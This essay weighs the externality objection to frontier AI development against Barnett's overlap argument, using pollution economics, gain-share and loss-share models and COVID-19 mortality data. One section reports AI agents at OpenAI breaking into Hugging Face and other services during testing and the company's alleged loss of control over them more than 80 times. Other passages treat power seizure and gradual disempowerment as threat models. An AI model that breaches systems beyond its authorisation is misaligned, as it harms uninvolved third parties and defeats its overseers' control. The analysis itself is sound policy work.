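# Do the people who gain from AI also bear its catastrophic risks? The overlap argument against the externality objection

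## The externality objection to AI deployment and the overlap reply

According to the externality objection, the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, collect the gains while everyone else bears most of the danger, so these companies take more risk than the rest of the world would choose. The reply, known as the overlap argument, is that a global catastrophe would kill or ruin the developers too, and AI's benefits reach most people, so those who gain and those at risk are largely the same. Writers on both sides take their vocabulary from the economics of pollution, where the stock example is a factory that pollutes a river.

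### A factory on a river

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. The economist Jean-Jacques Laffont's formal definition, cited in a Cato Institute article, adds that the effect must reach third parties by some route other than prices. Swimmers and anglers who can no longer use a river because of a paper mill's chemicals suffer an externality, but a baker who loses customers to a cheaper rival does not, because that loss comes through prices.

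Helbling (2017) explains in *Externalities*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund, that a polluter makes decisions based on its direct costs and chances of profit. It leaves out the medical bills, poorer quality of life and lost tourism downstream. The private cost of production is therefore lower than the social cost, which includes everyone's losses, so the polluter produces too much.

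Suppose a factory earns its owner 10 million a year and does 15 million of damage to a village downstream. A filter would cost 4 million a year and cut the damage to 3 million. The owner lives elsewhere and considers only their own profit, which is 10 million without the filter and 6 million with it. They therefore leave it out, even if they know about the damage and wish the village no harm. When the village's losses are included, the factory produces a net loss of 5 million a year without the filter and a net gain of 3 million with it, so installing the filter would be the right choice.

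People internalise a cost or benefit when they bear or receive it themselves, so that it counts in their own decisions. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments achieve this with a tax equal to the harm. Under such a tax, the owner would lose 5 million without the filter and make 3 million with it. These figures equal society's overall loss and gain, so the owner fits the filter. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) opens with the example of smoke from a factory. Coase observed that most economists in Pigou's tradition wanted to make the factory owner liable for the damage, but he looked instead at bargains between the factory and its neighbours. According to Helbling, such bargains require clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information. None of these conditions seems likely to hold between an AI company and eight billion people.

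Externalities can also be positive. When a firm pays for research, other firms use the resulting knowledge for free, so the firm's return is smaller than society's and it does too little research. Positive externalities get less attention in arguments about AI, but they matter a good deal to the overlap argument.

The river example also separates three roles in a risky choice. The beneficiary gains from the choice, the risk-bearer may suffer the harm, and the decision-maker chooses. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) begins by sorting the people concerned into these roles. One person may hold several of them, and the next step is to look for ethically troubling combinations. One such combination is the absent factory owner, who is both beneficiary and decision-maker while the villagers are only risk-bearers. If the village owned the factory and ran it by vote,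 every household would hold all three roles. The village as a whole would directly face the loss of 5 million or the gain of 3 million, so it would have reason to fit the filter without a tax.

In AI, the insiders are those who build, own or direct frontier AI, and the outsiders are everyone else. Much of the dispute is about whether insiders are like the absent owner, or whether insiders and outsiders together are more like the village with its own factory.

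### The objection in premises

In June 2024, Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving, published a clear version of the objection in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024). The guide compares AI companies to chemical firms that pollute rivers and to large banks whose failure endangers the financial system. The argument runs as follows.

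1. Companies that develop powerful AI stand to earn enormous profits from it.
2. The costs of these systems, including any catastrophe they cause, fall on society at large.
3. A company acts on the costs and benefits that reach it, and gives too little weight to those that reach other people.
4. AI companies will therefore take more risk, and invest less in safety, than would be best for everyone taken together.

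Barnes added that when competition is fierce, even well-meaning companies have less and less to spend on reducing harm. This argument is separate from the externality objection. A monopolist can pollute a river without any competition, and companies that would suffer badly from their own mistakes might still race. The practical conclusion in Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* was that philanthropists should step in, because companies were racing without appropriate caution and governments lacked the means to restrain them.

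The objection has less to prove if AI developers are compared to banks rather than to polluting factories. The owner of a polluting factory may live a hundred miles upstream and lose nothing. When a bank fails, its shareholders lose their stake and its managers lose their jobs, but depositors, borrowers and taxpayers can lose far more. Helbling treats moral hazard, in which a decision-maker pursues private gain without bearing the full consequences, as a form of externality. On the bank comparison, the premise about costs requires only that most of the cost of a catastrophe fall on others, even if the developers are harmed too.

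The same reasoning has since appeared in official assessments. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe developers' weak incentive to reduce harm as a typical market failure. Their example is an AI system that people use to make sexual images of others without consent, where the victims bear the psychological and social harm. They also doubt whether liability law, a common way to make producers pay for the harm they cause, suits general-purpose AI, because harms are difficult to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread among developers, application builders, deployers and users.

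*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lends some support to the externality objection. The experts gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% probability of a catastrophic outcome, even in a scenario where companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safeguards. They held developers and governments primarily responsible for most of the risks. The paper concludes that regulation, liability or compulsory insurance could internalise costs that companies do not now bear. The ratings cover the size of the risks and who should answer for them, but not how the damage would divide between developers and everyone else, which may differ from risk to risk.

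As in the river case, the victims of image abuse are not the company that trained the model, so the overlap argument does not apply. The victims of a global catastrophe, however, would include the company's engineers, executives and shareholders.

### Barnett's reply

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, first made this point on 24 June 2024, in a comment on Barnes's announcement of the guide on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Barnett granted that AI, like any technology, has negative externalities. But he argued that an existential risk, one that threatens human extinction or something comparably final, falls on developers as well as on society. He concluded that it is unclear whether a rational and fully informed developer has any incentive to race dangerously.

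Barnett saw the main danger as a "knowledge problem," the difficulty of predicting the long-term effects of deploying AI widely. A developer may act unwisely out of ignorance even if it would not gain from being reckless. This matters for policy because a government might respond to a large externality by taxing AI development, or regulating it to similar effect, while the better response to ignorance is to learn more about how AI is likely to unfold. The distinction is a good one, though the two problems can make each other worse. A company that would bear only part of the harm from a disaster also has less reason to fund research that might reveal the danger in advance.

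Barnett gave the fuller version on 11 May 2025, in a comment on Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* The essay argues against treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the smartest people at almost everything, as inevitable. Sharpe had described a coordination problem in which everyone might privately think the race is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Barnett disputed this, drawing a comparison with a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a single planner weighs a population's growth against its risk of extinction. Barnett's argument has four steps.

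1. Extinction spares nobody, developers included. They cannot pass the harm to an outside group as a factory passes on its effluent.
2. The main benefits of AI, higher incomes and earlier medical advances, also spread widely and do not stop at the company that finishes first.
3. Each developer's private calculation therefore already contains much of the social one.
4. The apparent race among developers thus reflects different beliefs about the value of growth and about how steeply risk rises with capability. It is not a commons problem, in which each party gains by taking more although all would prefer joint restraint.

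In support, Barnett pointed out that the large developers would lose billions of dollars in equity in a catastrophic failure, and that their founders and staff live in the "metaphorical blast radius" with everyone else.

The third step can be read in two ways. On the first reading, developers internalise the danger because their own deaths and losses weigh so heavily with them that they are about as careful as the world would want. On the second, a developer ignores most of the harm to other people but also most of the benefit to them, much as the research firm ignores what its discoveries are worth to others, and the two omissions cancel out. If a developer receives a small part of the total gain and bears an equally small part of the total loss, it may still choose as society would. Barnett's wording, that the private calculus contains "a big slice of the social calculus", is compatible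 with either reading, and the 2024 comment explicitly includes the possibility that AI's positive externalities might outweigh its negative ones.

The difference matters because people do not necessarily internalise a harm just because it is global. Helbling's example is climate change. It harms the whole world, including the people who profit from emissions, yet few mechanisms exist to make them account for the damage. The overlap argument works only if developers either weigh their own exposure heavily enough to change what they do, or have a share in the gains no larger than their share in the losses.

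The overlap argument's opening premise applies only to catastrophes that would hit insiders and outsiders alike. Extinction would by definition fall on everyone, but much of what people fear from AI stops short of it. An AI-assisted attack on one country's power grid would not affect both groups alike, and neither would a seizure of power by a small group that controlled the strongest systems, since that group might consist of insiders.

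The premise about benefits depends on how the gains divide between rich and poor, who receives them first, and who has the most years left to enjoy them or to lose. There is evidence that the gains are spread widely. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by early 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a third of American wealth is in equities, and roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI. But Bengio and colleagues also estimate that adoption remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Use is also a loose measure of gain, since a student with a free chatbot and an early shareholder in the company that made it both count as beneficiaries, however different their gains.

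The private calculation includes much of the social one only to the extent that sharing the danger means facing all of its potential harm. Even if it does, that leaves open how much risk a population should accept for its own gains, since people can make a bad gamble even when they bear all of its consequences.

The last step depends on whether developers who agreed about the risk would keep racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models players who do, even though the catastrophe would strike them all. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. A company already moving at its preferred speed would have no obvious need for such help. However, signing the request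 does not amount to admitting that the present speed is too high, and a signatory could hold Barnett's view of the race so far and still want a way to slow development later.

### Incentives, fairness and consent

"Externality" has a narrow meaning in economics, but as an accusation against AI companies it usually combines three complaints: the decision-maker has the wrong incentives and so takes risks that do more harm than good, counting everyone; the distribution is unfair, with gains going to some people and harm to others; and those exposed had no say. The river example shows that these complaints can arise separately, if we keep the earlier figures, in which the filter still leaves 3 million of damage a year, and vary the arrangement.

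| Arrangement | Wrong incentives? | Unfair distribution? | No say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent owner, no tax, no filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A distant government taxes the damage and keeps the money; the owner fits the filter | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but the money goes to the villagers as compensation | No | Largely settled | Yes |
| The village owns the factory, votes on it and splits the income equally | No | Only if some households suffer more of the damage | Only for households that lose the vote |

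An economist who cared only about the total could stop at the second line of the table, because the factory now does more good than harm and the owner has every reason to keep it that way. But the villagers still have dirty water, and the tax revenue goes to someone else. The philosopher Rutger Claassen, in *Externalities as a basis for regulation* (2016), criticises economic analyses of externalities on this ground, arguing that they are utilitarian and cannot take account of values such as freedom and justice. Claassen proposes a closer link to the harm principle in political philosophy, which would require a theory of people's basic interests to determine when someone has imposed a harm. Hansson also keeps these questions separate, first weighing each individual's risks and benefits and then analysing distribution, rights and power, each on its own.

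Barnett's argument is about incentives. If it succeeds, developers have reason to be roughly as careful as the rest of humanity would want, and there is little need for a tax to correct their incentives.

The overlap reply only partly answers the concern about fairness. A world in which everyone gains something and everyone could die is fairer than one in which a few people gain and others die. But one person might make a fortune from AI while another gets somewhat better medical advice, and both would lose their lives in a catastrophe. Showing that the beneficiaries and the risk-bearers are the same people therefore does not show that the exchange is reasonable for each of them.

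The overlap argument is weakest on consent, because overlap between those who gain and those at risk leaves open who decides. A surgical patient both receives the benefit and bears the risk, but a surgeon who operates on a competent adult without asking still does wrong. With AI, a small number of insiders decide, and there is some evidence that outsiders would decide differently. In US polling reported by Fortune (2025), 5% of adults supported the status quo of unregulated development, while 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence, AI that outperforms all of humanity at most cognitive tasks, until it is provably safe and controllable. The figures deserve some caution because they cover only one country and because the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit campaigning for a moratorium, published the poll alongside an open letter calling for one. But the respondents face the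 same catastrophic risks as the developers and can expect some of the same benefits, and most of them wanted a condition that the developers had not accepted.

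## Which AI catastrophes would fall on everyone

The overlap argument rests on the premise that AI developers could not escape a catastrophe their own systems caused. How far that is true depends on the kind of catastrophe. Even a catastrophe that affects everyone can harm some people less than others, and a developer who expects to suffer half as much as the average person has less reason to be careful than one who expects to suffer just as much.

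| Catastrophe | Who is exposed | Who could protect themselves | Could insiders come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Everyone | Nobody | No |
| Engineered pandemic | Everyone, to different degrees | People who can isolate or get treatment first | Unlikely, but they might lose less |
| Failure of power, finance or other infrastructure | People who depend on the failed system | People with savings, supplies or somewhere else to go | Some might, if the failure is far away or hits a rival |
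| Seizure of power by a small group using AI | Everyone outside the group | Members of the group and perhaps their allies | Yes, if they belong to the group |
| Gradual loss of human influence over institutions | Everyone in the end, people with little wealth first | Owners of valuable assets, for a time | Yes, for a time |

### Extinction and near-extinction

Extinction best fits the premise that the people who gain from AI also bear its catastrophic risks. Wealth, early warning and political connections would not save anyone, and shares in an AI company would be worthless. Fortune (2023) quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describing the bad case for AI as "lights-out for all of us".

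The premise is weaker even for a disaster that stops just short of extinction. Discussions of existential risk often group such disasters with extinction, but one that killed 90% of humanity would leave about 800 million survivors. The insiders of all AI companies combined would be a tiny fraction of that number. They might die at the same rate as everyone else or be much better placed to survive, and the size of the disaster alone does not determine which.

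### Pandemics

In an engineered pandemic, someone releases a disease that they have made more dangerous, perhaps with an AI system's help. The disease could reach every country and the people who built the system. But COVID-19 also reached nearly everyone, and within the same country it killed some groups at much higher rates than others.

*From test to rest* compared income groups in the Netherlands at each stage from COVID-19 testing to hospital, intensive care and death. After adjusting for differences in testing and admission, it found that people in the lowest income group were 83% more likely to die with COVID-19 than people in the highest (95% confidence interval 55% to 116%). Differences in testing did not explain any of the gap.

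*Disparities in COVID-19 fatalities among working Californians* compares age-adjusted death rates across occupations for workers aged 18 to 64 in 2020. Several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California.

| Occupational group | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 workers |
|---|---|
| All workers | 30.0 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 78.0 |
| Material moving | 77.8 |
| Construction and extraction | 62.4 |
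| Food preparation and serving | 46.0 |

Nine occupational groups had death rates above the average, and none of them works mainly at a desk. Sex may account for part of the difference, because men died at nearly three times the rate of women and many of the jobs with high death rates are done mostly by men. However, death rates also differed by occupation among women alone.

Comparisons between places give a smaller gap. *Association between median household income, state Medicaid expansion status, and COVID-19 outcomes* reports 113 deaths per 100,000 people in the poorest quarter of US counties and 72 in the richest quarter, a difference of 57%. Adjusting for other county characteristics reduced the difference to 22%. County averages are a rough guide to what happened to individuals, since every county has rich and poor residents. The gap in deaths also varied with whether a state had expanded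 Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which suggests that unequal exposure depends partly on policy.

Wealth did not always protect people from COVID-19. The review *Prerequisite for COVID-19 Prediction* reports that lower income was associated with more deaths in Sweden, Belgium and Mexico, but that in the Chinese city of Shenzhen the first wave was more likely to reach wealthier and larger neighbourhoods. This may be because their residents travelled more. AI executives and researchers also travel a lot, and a disease that spread unnoticed for several weeks could infect them before anyone knew to isolate.

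It is hard to tell how far these figures apply to an engineered pandemic. During COVID-19, a software engineer could stay home and order groceries, while the people who picked, packed and delivered them could not work from home. This protection lasts only as long as other people keep going to work. If a disease killed a third of those who caught it, many delivery drivers and power-station staff would stay home, and the engineer would soon be short of food and electricity. But insiders might hear of an AI-assisted attack before the public does and be the first to use AI systems that design treatments.

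Much of the premise would hold even if death rates differed greatly between insiders and outsiders. Suppose that extinction and pandemics each account for half of an outsider's risk of dying because of AI, and that insiders die in pandemics at half the outsiders' rate. An insider then still faces three quarters of the outsider's risk, whereas a factory owner who lives upstream escapes the factory's water pollution.

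### Failures of infrastructure

An AI-assisted attack, or a fault in AI systems that run essential services, could shut down electricity, payments or hospital computers. The harm would fall first on people who depend on the failed system, such as patients on ventilators or families with no cash at home. A family with a generator and a second home in another region could wait for repairs in reasonable comfort.

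Wealth also changes how much a financial loss matters. Suppose a long blackout costs every household in a city $20,000 in lost income and repairs. A household with $10,000 in savings goes into debt and may lose its home, while a household with $5 million loses 0.4% of its wealth. In a real disaster, wealthy households might well lose more dollars, because they own more that can be damaged, but still lose a smaller share of their wealth. Someone who counted only dollars could then conclude that the rich had borne more than their share, even though poorer households had suffered far more.

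AI companies are especially vulnerable to a general collapse of the grid or the financial system because they need enormous amounts of electricity and a steady supply of investors' money. Such a collapse would stop their data centres and might bankrupt them, so they have a strong reason to prevent it. They have much less reason to prevent a blackout in a region where they have no data centres and few customers. People in poorer countries would often be the least able to recover, because those countries have smaller reserves and less backup equipment. Some insiders could profit, for example by selling protection against the next attack or by taking customers from a rival whose systems had failed.

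### Seizure of power

The premise fails if a small group uses AI to take control of a country or the world. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the necessary lead, a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". According to Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, superintelligence could give a military lead decisive even against nuclear deterrents, and armies without it would be hopelessly outclassed within years. The essay acknowledges that the limits of science are unknown and that many frictions could slow things down. It focuses on rival states, but a company's leaders or a faction within a government could hold the same advantage if they controlled the systems.

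If a group used AI to seize power, its members would benefit, while everyone else would lose their say in government and perhaps their freedom or their lives. The factory comparison understates the problem, because the absent owner does not gain power over the village.

But most insiders would not belong to the winning group. Suppose the leaders of one of five AI companies will seize power, each company's leaders are equally likely to succeed, and each winner gains as much as each loser loses. Each leader then has a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of losing, so their expected loss is 60% of an outsider's. Ordinary engineers might do no better than outsiders, even at the winning company, because rulers whose AI systems did the work would have little need for engineers. A government might also take the systems from the company that built them.

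Company leaders therefore have good reason to fear that someone else will seize power. But they have less reason than the public to want AI systems that nobody, including themselves, could use to seize it.

### Gradual loss of influence

People could lose influence gradually, without any single moment of disaster. AI systems would take over more of the work of companies, courts and government departments. People would keep their legal rights, but those institutions would depend less and less on their labour, spending or votes.

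People disagree about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Barnett distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people willingly hand over power through legal and economic processes. He considers the violent kind bad and the peaceful kind probably good, or at least neutral. He accepts that it would be bad if lawful actions by AIs left a large fraction of humanity destitute and dying, but he expects automation to create enough wealth to prevent this.

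In Barnett's account, people would live on charity, welfare payments, support from relatives, interest, dividends, asset sales and jobs for which customers prefer a human. Some of these sources are much more secure than others. Dividends go to shareholders, and ownership of AI companies is very unequal. Welfare payments depend on the government still having some reason to care about the recipients, and it would be losing that reason.

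An insider with a large shareholding could live well long after most people had lost their influence, and might gain influence in the early years as other people's declined. Insiders could eventually lose control too, since shareholders depend on courts to enforce their rights. But if that happened forty years later, many of today's executives would be dead, so the prospect would do little to make them careful now.

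### The dispute over bunkers

Some critics answer the overlap argument by pointing out that rich insiders have places to hide. Futurism's *Just in Case* cites 2017 reports that Peter Thiel, the founder of the data company Palantir, had obtained a New Zealand passport and owned a large property there as a refuge from societal collapse. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) give a more direct example in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the company's researchers, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and said that entry would be optional.

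Barnett replied to a post that said it was fairly likely that everyone would lose an AI race, but that Altman would be all right because he was having a bunker built. Barnett objected that these claims contradict each other, because Altman would die with everyone else if AI caused human extinction. He also argued that a survivor would still lose a great deal, since countless people they knew would be dead, the world economy would have collapsed, and they could no longer travel freely. He suggested that nobody offered a place in a bunker would stop caring what happened to the rest of the world.

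Barnett is right about extinction, and Altman appears to agree. Business Insider reported that when an interviewer asked Altman whether he had a bunker ready for AI, he said he had "structures" but would not call them a bunker, and added, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong." But the contradiction disappears if "everyone loses" means a disaster that some people survive. The argument then depends on Barnett's point about the survivor's losses.

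In a pandemic, a well-stocked shelter could save its owner's life, so the critics have a case. Barnett's second point still applies, because the owner would come out into a badly damaged world. The critics' case is strongest for an infrastructure failure lasting a few weeks or months. Someone with food, water and a generator could wait it out, avoid most of the suffering, and then return to something like normal life.

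A bunker would be of little help in the other two catastrophes. The winners of a struggle for power would not need one, and the losers could hardly hold out in one against an army with a decisive advantage. Sutskever nevertheless meant his bunker for a danger of this sort, since he reasoned that governments everywhere would want the technology and that his colleagues would need protection. Against a slow loss of influence, a bunker would be useless, while shares and political connections would help far more.

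Even a bunker that did not work could also make an executive less careful, if the executive believed it would. Altman's answer suggests that he, at least, does not have this false confidence about AGI.

### Incidents with identifiable victims

The recorded harms from AI agents have so far resembled river pollution, which harms the people downstream, much more than extinction, which would harm everyone. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, during a test, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had not chosen to run the test and stood to gain nothing particular from it.

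OpenAI did bear some of the cost. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent 3 million hours of chip time, which outside experts valued at $4 million to $15 million, on its own investigation. The company may have taken this computing from its existing research budget and so delayed other research. Forlini also expected OpenAI's handling of the affair to affect its share price when it goes public. But by then OpenAI had found that its agents had also breached four other services, which had their own systems to check and repair. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for computing worth $100 million to build cyber defences, but that figure does not measure the damage.

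On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance under state law because its conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

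*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is also seeking restitution for people and organisations that lost money, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. These remedies would make the company internalise harm to others, much as Pigou's tax does for the factory owner, although the penalties alone might be small. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, well below the lowest cost estimate for OpenAI's own investigation. The total could be much larger if a court counted violations differently, and restitution or surrendered profits could matter more than the penalties.

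The suit also bears on Barnett's view that the main danger is ignorance. Bonta calls the attack foreseeable because, he says, OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and that the test environment was flawed. OpenAI's staff have said that the agents acted in ways the company did not intend, which could be true even if Bonta is right. If a court accepts Bonta's account, the company's incentives will seem more to blame than its lack of knowledge. Pennsylvania is one of a group of states demanding information from OpenAI, and its attorney general made the externality objection in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. He warned that the consequences of releasing powerful systems without safeguards "can extend far beyond the companies developing them".

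A company relies on many of the same test environments, monitoring tools and staff to prevent small failures and large ones. This makes it difficult in practice to be careless with Hugging Face's servers but careful with its own employees' lives, a possibility Barnett could still raise after granting the points above. If most failures hurt other people, the company has little reason to pay for strong safeguards against them, and may have only weak ones when a failure comes that would hurt everyone. A company sufficiently afraid of extinction would build strong safeguards anyway, and Hugging Face would have benefited from them. The break-in suggests that OpenAI's interest in its own survival had not yet led it to build them, though the company may have judged that the models it was testing were too weak to threaten everyone.

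## Why belonging to both groups is not the same as facing the full cost

Even if no insider could escape an AI catastrophe and each would suffer as much as everyone else, developers could still take more risk than is good for humanity. Each developer might lose everything they have, but with eight billion people equally exposed, that would be only one eight-billionth of the total loss.

### A hundred people and no outsiders

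Imagine 100 identical people, each of whom can start a project that earns its owner 10. Every project also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which all 100 people, owners included, lose 100 each.

Starting a project earns its owner 10 and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which all 100 people lose 100 each. The owner's expected loss is 1, so they are 9 better off on average, whatever the others do. But the other 99 people each take on an expected loss of 1 too, which brings the group's expected loss to 100 for a gain of 10. If all 100 people reason this way and start a project, the disaster is certain, and each person gains 10 and loses 100. Each would have been 90 better off if nobody had started.

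This group has no outsiders. Everyone benefits, bears the risk, makes decisions and understands the danger, and nobody is racing anybody else. The village that owned its factory was in much the same position, except that it made one decision by vote. Here, each of the hundred people decides separately and leaves out the 99% of the harm that falls on the others.

Owners would stop out of fear for themselves if the disaster were bad enough. If it cost each person more than 1,000, an owner's expected cost would exceed 10 and nobody would start. But the group would do best to stop if the disaster cost each person more than 10. Between 10 and 1,000, every owner goes ahead despite the danger to everyone. Barnett could reply that extinction would cost each person more than 1,000, because most people value their own lives very highly. But the threshold depends on how much each project adds to the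 risk. If a project added only one chance in 10,000, the disaster would have to cost its owner more than 100,000 to deter them.

Concern for other people also helps. An owner who weighted every other person's loss at just over one eleventh of their own would not go ahead with the project. In a population of eight billion, a far smaller weight would be enough if the owner multiplied it by eight billion, but few people's concern for strangers grows in proportion to the number affected.

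The result also changes if the gains are shared. If each project's 10 were split equally among all 100 people, the owner would receive 0.1 and still face an expected harm of 1, so nobody would start a project, which is the right outcome for the group. If the project were worth 500 in total, the owner would receive 5 and go ahead. That would also be right, since the group would gain 500 for an expected harm of 100. The owner's choice matches the group's interest in both cases because the owner now ignores 99% of the benefit as well as 99% of the harm.

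### The gain share and the loss share

A short formula covers all of these cases. Let B be the total gain to everyone if a technology works out, L the total loss if it causes a catastrophe, and p the probability of the catastrophe. Counting everyone, society should proceed if

(1 − p) × B > p × L

which is the same as saying that p must be below B / (B + L). This is society's acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still choose to go ahead.

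A decision-maker who considers only their own interests receives a fraction b of the gain, their gain share, and bears a fraction l of the loss, their loss share. They proceed if

(1 − p) × b × B > p × l × L

If b equals l, the two fractions cancel and the decision-maker chooses as society would. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the ratio b/l. For example, if a technology has a total gain of 1 and a total loss of 99, society's threshold is 1%.

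| Gain share divided by loss share | Highest risk the decision-maker accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | About 9.2% |
| 100 | About 50% |

A developer with a ratio of 10 would go ahead at a 5% risk, even though the world's expected loss, after subtracting the expected gains, would be four times what the technology is worth when it works. A developer with a ratio of 0.1 would refuse a 0.5% risk, even though taking it would benefit the world in expectation. In the original hundred-person case the ratio is 100, because each owner keeps the whole gain from a project and bears a hundredth of the loss.

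The overlap argument therefore depends on whether developers' loss share is at least roughly as large as their gain share.

### How much of the gain innovators keep

The best evidence for the overlap argument is about the share of the gains that companies keep. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since the late 1940s. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. If AI companies keep a similar share, about 98% of the value they create goes to others, so they might build too little and too cautiously.

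Whether a developer takes too much risk depends on how its share of the loss compares with its share of the gain. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion would receive 2.2% of the gain. An accident that wiped it out and cost everyone else $3.5 trillion would leave it bearing 22% of the loss. Its ratio of gain share to loss share would be 0.1, making it ten times too cautious. If a catastrophe instead destroyed $500 trillion of wealth worldwide, including the developer, its loss share would be 0.2% and its ratio would be 11. It would then accept a 10% risk where society would accept 1%.

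On these figures, a company has good reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin it and hurt other people moderately, but too little reason to avoid one that would ruin everyone. It has only one trillion dollars to lose, however much the rest of the world loses. This is awkward for the overlap argument, because extinction is the case where it best describes who would be harmed.

Nordhaus's 2.2% is also an average over several decades and many industries, most of them competitive. A company whose systems stayed well ahead of its rivals' could charge more and keep a larger share, while one that released its models for anyone to copy might keep a smaller one.

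### Money or welfare

Companies may measure gains in dollars, but the people who run them also care about how the money affects their lives. Gains matter less to people who are already rich, and so do the losses in a long blackout. Economists often assume, as a rough approximation, that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare.

Consider one insider and 978 outsiders who each earn $1,000 a year. A new technology would raise each outsider's income by $1,000 and the insider's by $22,000, so the insider would receive 2.2% of the total gain. A catastrophe would kill all 979 people. If every life counts equally, the insider would bear about 0.1% of the loss. Suppose again that society's threshold is 1%.

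| Insider's income before | Insider's income after | Risk accepted, counting gains in money | Risk accepted, counting gains in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $23,000 | About 18% | About 4.4% |
| $22,000 | $44,000 | About 18% | 1% |
| $220,000 | $242,000 | About 18% | About 0.14% |

If gains are measured in money, the insider in every row appears too willing to take risks, because their 2.2% share of the gains is more than twenty times their share of the deaths. But if gains are measured in welfare, the insider's incentives depend on how much the technology improves their life compared with other people's. The first insider becomes 23 times richer while everyone else's income doubles, so they take too much risk. The second insider's income doubles like everyone else's, so their incentives are right. The third was already rich, gains 10%, and would turn down risks that the outsiders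 should want to take.

Barnett's argument is strongest for the third kind of insider. A founder who is already a billionaire gains little comfort from further billions and has as much life to lose as anyone. But a board that tries to maximise the share price will act more in line with the money column. The welfare column also leaves out fame, power and the satisfaction of building the technology first. These may matter more to a billionaire than money does, and they go almost entirely to insiders.

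### People who endanger themselves along with everyone else

In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, gave two examples of people who knowingly add to a risk of extinction. In the first, someone needs a lawyer and can pay $100 for an AI system or $10,000 for a human. They care about humanity, and they believe that the AI lawyer has bad motives and that giving resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humans. But hiring it would add only slightly to the problem, and they will not spend thousands of dollars more to avoid such a small harm.

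This client is an ordinary user of AI who owns no part of the company that made it. Most discussion of the externality objection is about developers, but users can impose risks on one another in the same way. The more widely AI's benefits spread, the more people are in the client's position, each saving $9,900 and adding a little to a danger they all share. Wide benefits help the overlap argument by lowering the developers' gain share, but they can also put the whole population in the same situation as the hundred people with their projects.

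In Grace's second example, someone must choose between deploying the largest AI model so far and trying to call off the project. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. They value humanity's future a great deal, but not ten times as much as their own career, and calling off the project would badly damage that career. To them, the expected loss from deploying the model is less than a tenth of a career, so they deploy it.

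The example depends on the number ten. Someone who valued humanity's future, including their own life, at more than 100 careers would cancel the project even if it meant giving up their whole career. Many people would say they value it that highly, but their behaviour often suggests otherwise. An engineer who would pay $200,000 to remove a 1% chance of dying would accept that chance in return for shares worth $2 million.

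Some testimony suggests that developers reason this way. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, says that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He attributes their decision to continue to both commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology first. This is one employee's account of many people's motives, but if it is right, sharing the danger has worried these developers but has not made them stop.

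Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, is more sceptical that people would build something so dangerous. His starting point is that an unsafe technology can hardly make the world much worse if its failures mostly hurt the people who use it. When the risk of dying in a plane crash outweighs the value of flying, people do not fly, and when it does not, they fly and are better off on average. In his view a technology does great harm through accidents only when several conditions hold together:

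- each unit of it gives its user a large enough benefit;
- it puts the user at little enough personal risk;
- it puts other people at a large enough risk;
- its safety improves slowly enough for the danger to last.

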